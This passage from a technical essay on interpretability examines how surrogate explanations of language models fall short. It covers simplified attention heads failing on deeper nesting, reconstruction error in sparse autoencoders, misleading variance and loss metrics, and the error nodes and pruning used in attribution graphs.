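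"Familiar" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences in the same way as the training set, almost all had new arrangements, and the results nearly matched those for long sequences with new arrangements. An ordinary test on fresh data would therefore have revealed that failure. The deeper sequences are better evidence of a failure that such a test would miss.

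The researchers found a similar gap with code. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. That head seemed to copy names by finding an earlier occurrence and attending to what came next.

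### Why a test on familiar data is not enough

In charts of the bracket model's keys and queries, the main dimensions showed roughly how deep a bracket was and whether its depth was odd or even. After simplification, the model tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, which suggests that the simplification kept the odd-or-even distinction but lost the exact depth.

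In an invented example of why this can go unnoticed, capital letters are opening brackets and small letters close them. One rule closes the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, while a simpler rule checks only whether the depth is odd or even.

| Sequence so far | Current depth | Exact rule closes | Odd-or-even rule closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 2 | B | B |
| A B b | 1 | A | A |
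| A B C c b | 1 | A | C, which is already closed |

The two rules agree on every sequence nested at most two deep, so no number of tests on such sequences can distinguish them. They can differ once the nesting reaches three levels. A perfect score on familiar data shows only that the model can do without the dropped information on that data. This is why the range of data matters in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness.

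Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap. But SVD could still drop an important feature if the model represents it only weakly, perhaps because the feature is rare.

Mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error:

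original's loss ≤ surrogate's loss + average gap between the two + penalty for missing features.

The penalty covers new texts that need features absent from an earlier sample. To estimate these quantities from data, they add a margin for sampling error. This margin is valid only if the test texts are drawn at random from the same source as the texts the guarantee is about. The guarantee concerns an average, and they count it as informative if it beats guessing uniformly among all tokens, so it couldn't rule out a failure on unusually deep brackets.

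Some evidence suggests that autoencoders do worse on unfamiliar data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs to Llama 3.1 8B activate more features and often produce larger reconstruction errors. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data contained concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. The autoencoder then failed to reconstruct concept 1 with concept 3. A slower method that searches for features separately for each input succeeded, so a short list of features could describe the new combination, but the autoencoder's encoder failed to find it.

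### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually measure how much a reconstruction loses by writing it back into the model and recording the rise in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *ScopeSAE* that an ordinary TopK autoencoder with 64 active features raised the loss of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.10, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of every correct token by about 10%.

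Researchers often report this as the share of loss "recovered", compared with setting the activations to zero. This can make the result sound better than it is, because almost anything is better than zeroing. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 7, a rise of 0.10 counts as 98.6% recovered.

Zeng and colleagues' method lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the original activations, but it uses the correct next token to choose which layer to reconstruct. A model making a real prediction doesn't have that token, so this result doesn't show that the omitted part was noise.

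Losses add up when researchers replace several layers with autoencoder reconstructions. In *ReSAE* (2026), replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398, even with 320 active features and with each layer reconstructed from its original activations. That was the best result in the comparison, though the autoencoders that achieved it explained less of the variance than ordinary ones did.

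Variance explained can be a very poor guide when a model has a few very large activations, because these can put nearly all the variance in one direction. If the total variance is 1,000 and 999 of it lies in one direction, an autoencoder that reproduces that direction perfectly and misses a third of everything else still explains 99.97%. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models they tested, standard autoencoders missed 12 to 33% of the variance outside that direction.

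The problem affects some published autoencoders more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share was about twice as high outside the main direction, but for three other sets it was only 2 to 5% higher. Some developers avoid most of the distortion by rescaling the activations first.

The large direction can also produce misleading lists of important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. They then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in the new autoencoder, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is probably because an autoencoder can build one direction from many combinations of features. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −1), which contains a −1 that was not in the original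 activation. This error raises the loss and makes the removed feature look important, even though another training run might have used different features.

Delisle and Tan solved most of this by subtracting the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match in another run. The autoencoder also reconstructed weaker components better, with the error outside the main direction falling by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

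### Whether the remainder has structure

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder, which is the original activations minus the reconstruction. They tried to predict it from the original activations with a linear formula, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The formula typically accounted for about half of the remainder, with a range of 15 to 72% across autoencoders. It predicted the remainder's size even better. Larger autoencoders also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

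The remainder can be predictable without being meaningful. If the activations contained only noise in one direction and the autoencoder ignored that direction, the remainder would be that noise, and a linear formula could predict it perfectly from the activations.

The effect on the model is better evidence. Engels and colleagues added back either the linearly predictable part or the rest, and each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. So the model used both parts, or at least worked less well without them.

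The two parts of the remainder may need different remedies. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linearly predictable part shrank as autoencoders got larger, which suggests that it includes features smaller autoencoders hadn't learned. The other part stayed about the same size if the number of active features was fixed, so making autoencoders larger may never remove the whole remainder. A second autoencoder trained on this other part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret.

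A small remainder wouldn't prove the features are right either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One type explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features in the same test, but only 43% when some features were more common than others. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders for one layer of a Gemma model and found almost no relation between reconstruction quality and how well the effects of individual features predicted their combined effect.

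### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Some explanations show what they leave out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model reaches one output. They first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the part of each layer that processes tokens separately computes from its input. The transcoder then replaces that part.

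When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model with these replacements, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the two probably agree more often on easier text. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A surrogate that disagrees with the model half the time wouldn't explain much, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

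1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights.
2. At each layer and token, calculate the difference between the original's output and the transcoder's.
3. Add these differences to the surrogate as fixed error terms, and fix the attention weights at their recorded values.

The surrogate now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. In the graph, lines connect the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. Each error term appears as an error node. These nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, with lines leading out of them but none leading in.

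Error nodes flag an omission much better than a blank area in a heat map does, because they show where the omission occurs and how strongly it affects later steps. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning that features and words supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes and error nodes supplied the rest. A stricter score, which counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, was 0.61. *CodeCircuit* (2026) adds up the influence of error nodes to measure how much of a computation remains unexplained.

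An error node shows that part of the computation is missing from the explanation, but not what that part was. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues asked it for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

Other omissions do not appear in the graph as nodes. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. In one example, the model correctly chose "B" in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it missed the important step of how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The graph also omits inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has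 switched off its "can't answer" feature.

The exact match also holds for only one prompt, because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to the input. If a researcher changes a feature to test the graph, the true error may change too, but the error node stays fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that the surrogate predicted the effects of such changes reasonably well one layer later, but considerably less well over further layers.

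Li found a related problem in graphs that connect TopK autoencoders. These graphs assume that the same features stay active after a change, but removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. For one pair of autoencoders, the typical error in the predicted feature strengths was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Recalculating which features would be active lowered the error to 0.121. Yet the corrected strengths were worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change, because the features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activations than the model made.

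### What pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of lines, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output, counting every path, and keep the top nodes that together account for a chosen share of that influence, 80% by default. The table shows how pruning changes a graph of a model completing an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
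|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The score counts pruned nodes as errors, so it shows how much pruning removes. The drawing doesn't show this unless the score appears next to it. Pruning can also remove error nodes, so readers lose the warning those nodes provided.

Many small influences can together decide an answer. Suppose one feature adds 8 to a token's score and 100 others add 0.02 each, for a total of 10, while the closest rival scores 9. Pruning the graph to 80% of the total influence leaves only the first feature. The graph then seems to explain why the token scored highest, but that feature alone would have left it below its rival. Subtracting the average from the maps of the pneumonia X-rays hid spread-out evidence in the same way.

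The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand and show only the part of the pruned graph they find most noteworthy. They leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that detect a maths problem, and deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagram accounts for. Researchers could remedy this by adding a single node for everything removed, labelled with its total influence. They could also run an elimination test on the original model by switching off all the omitted features at once.
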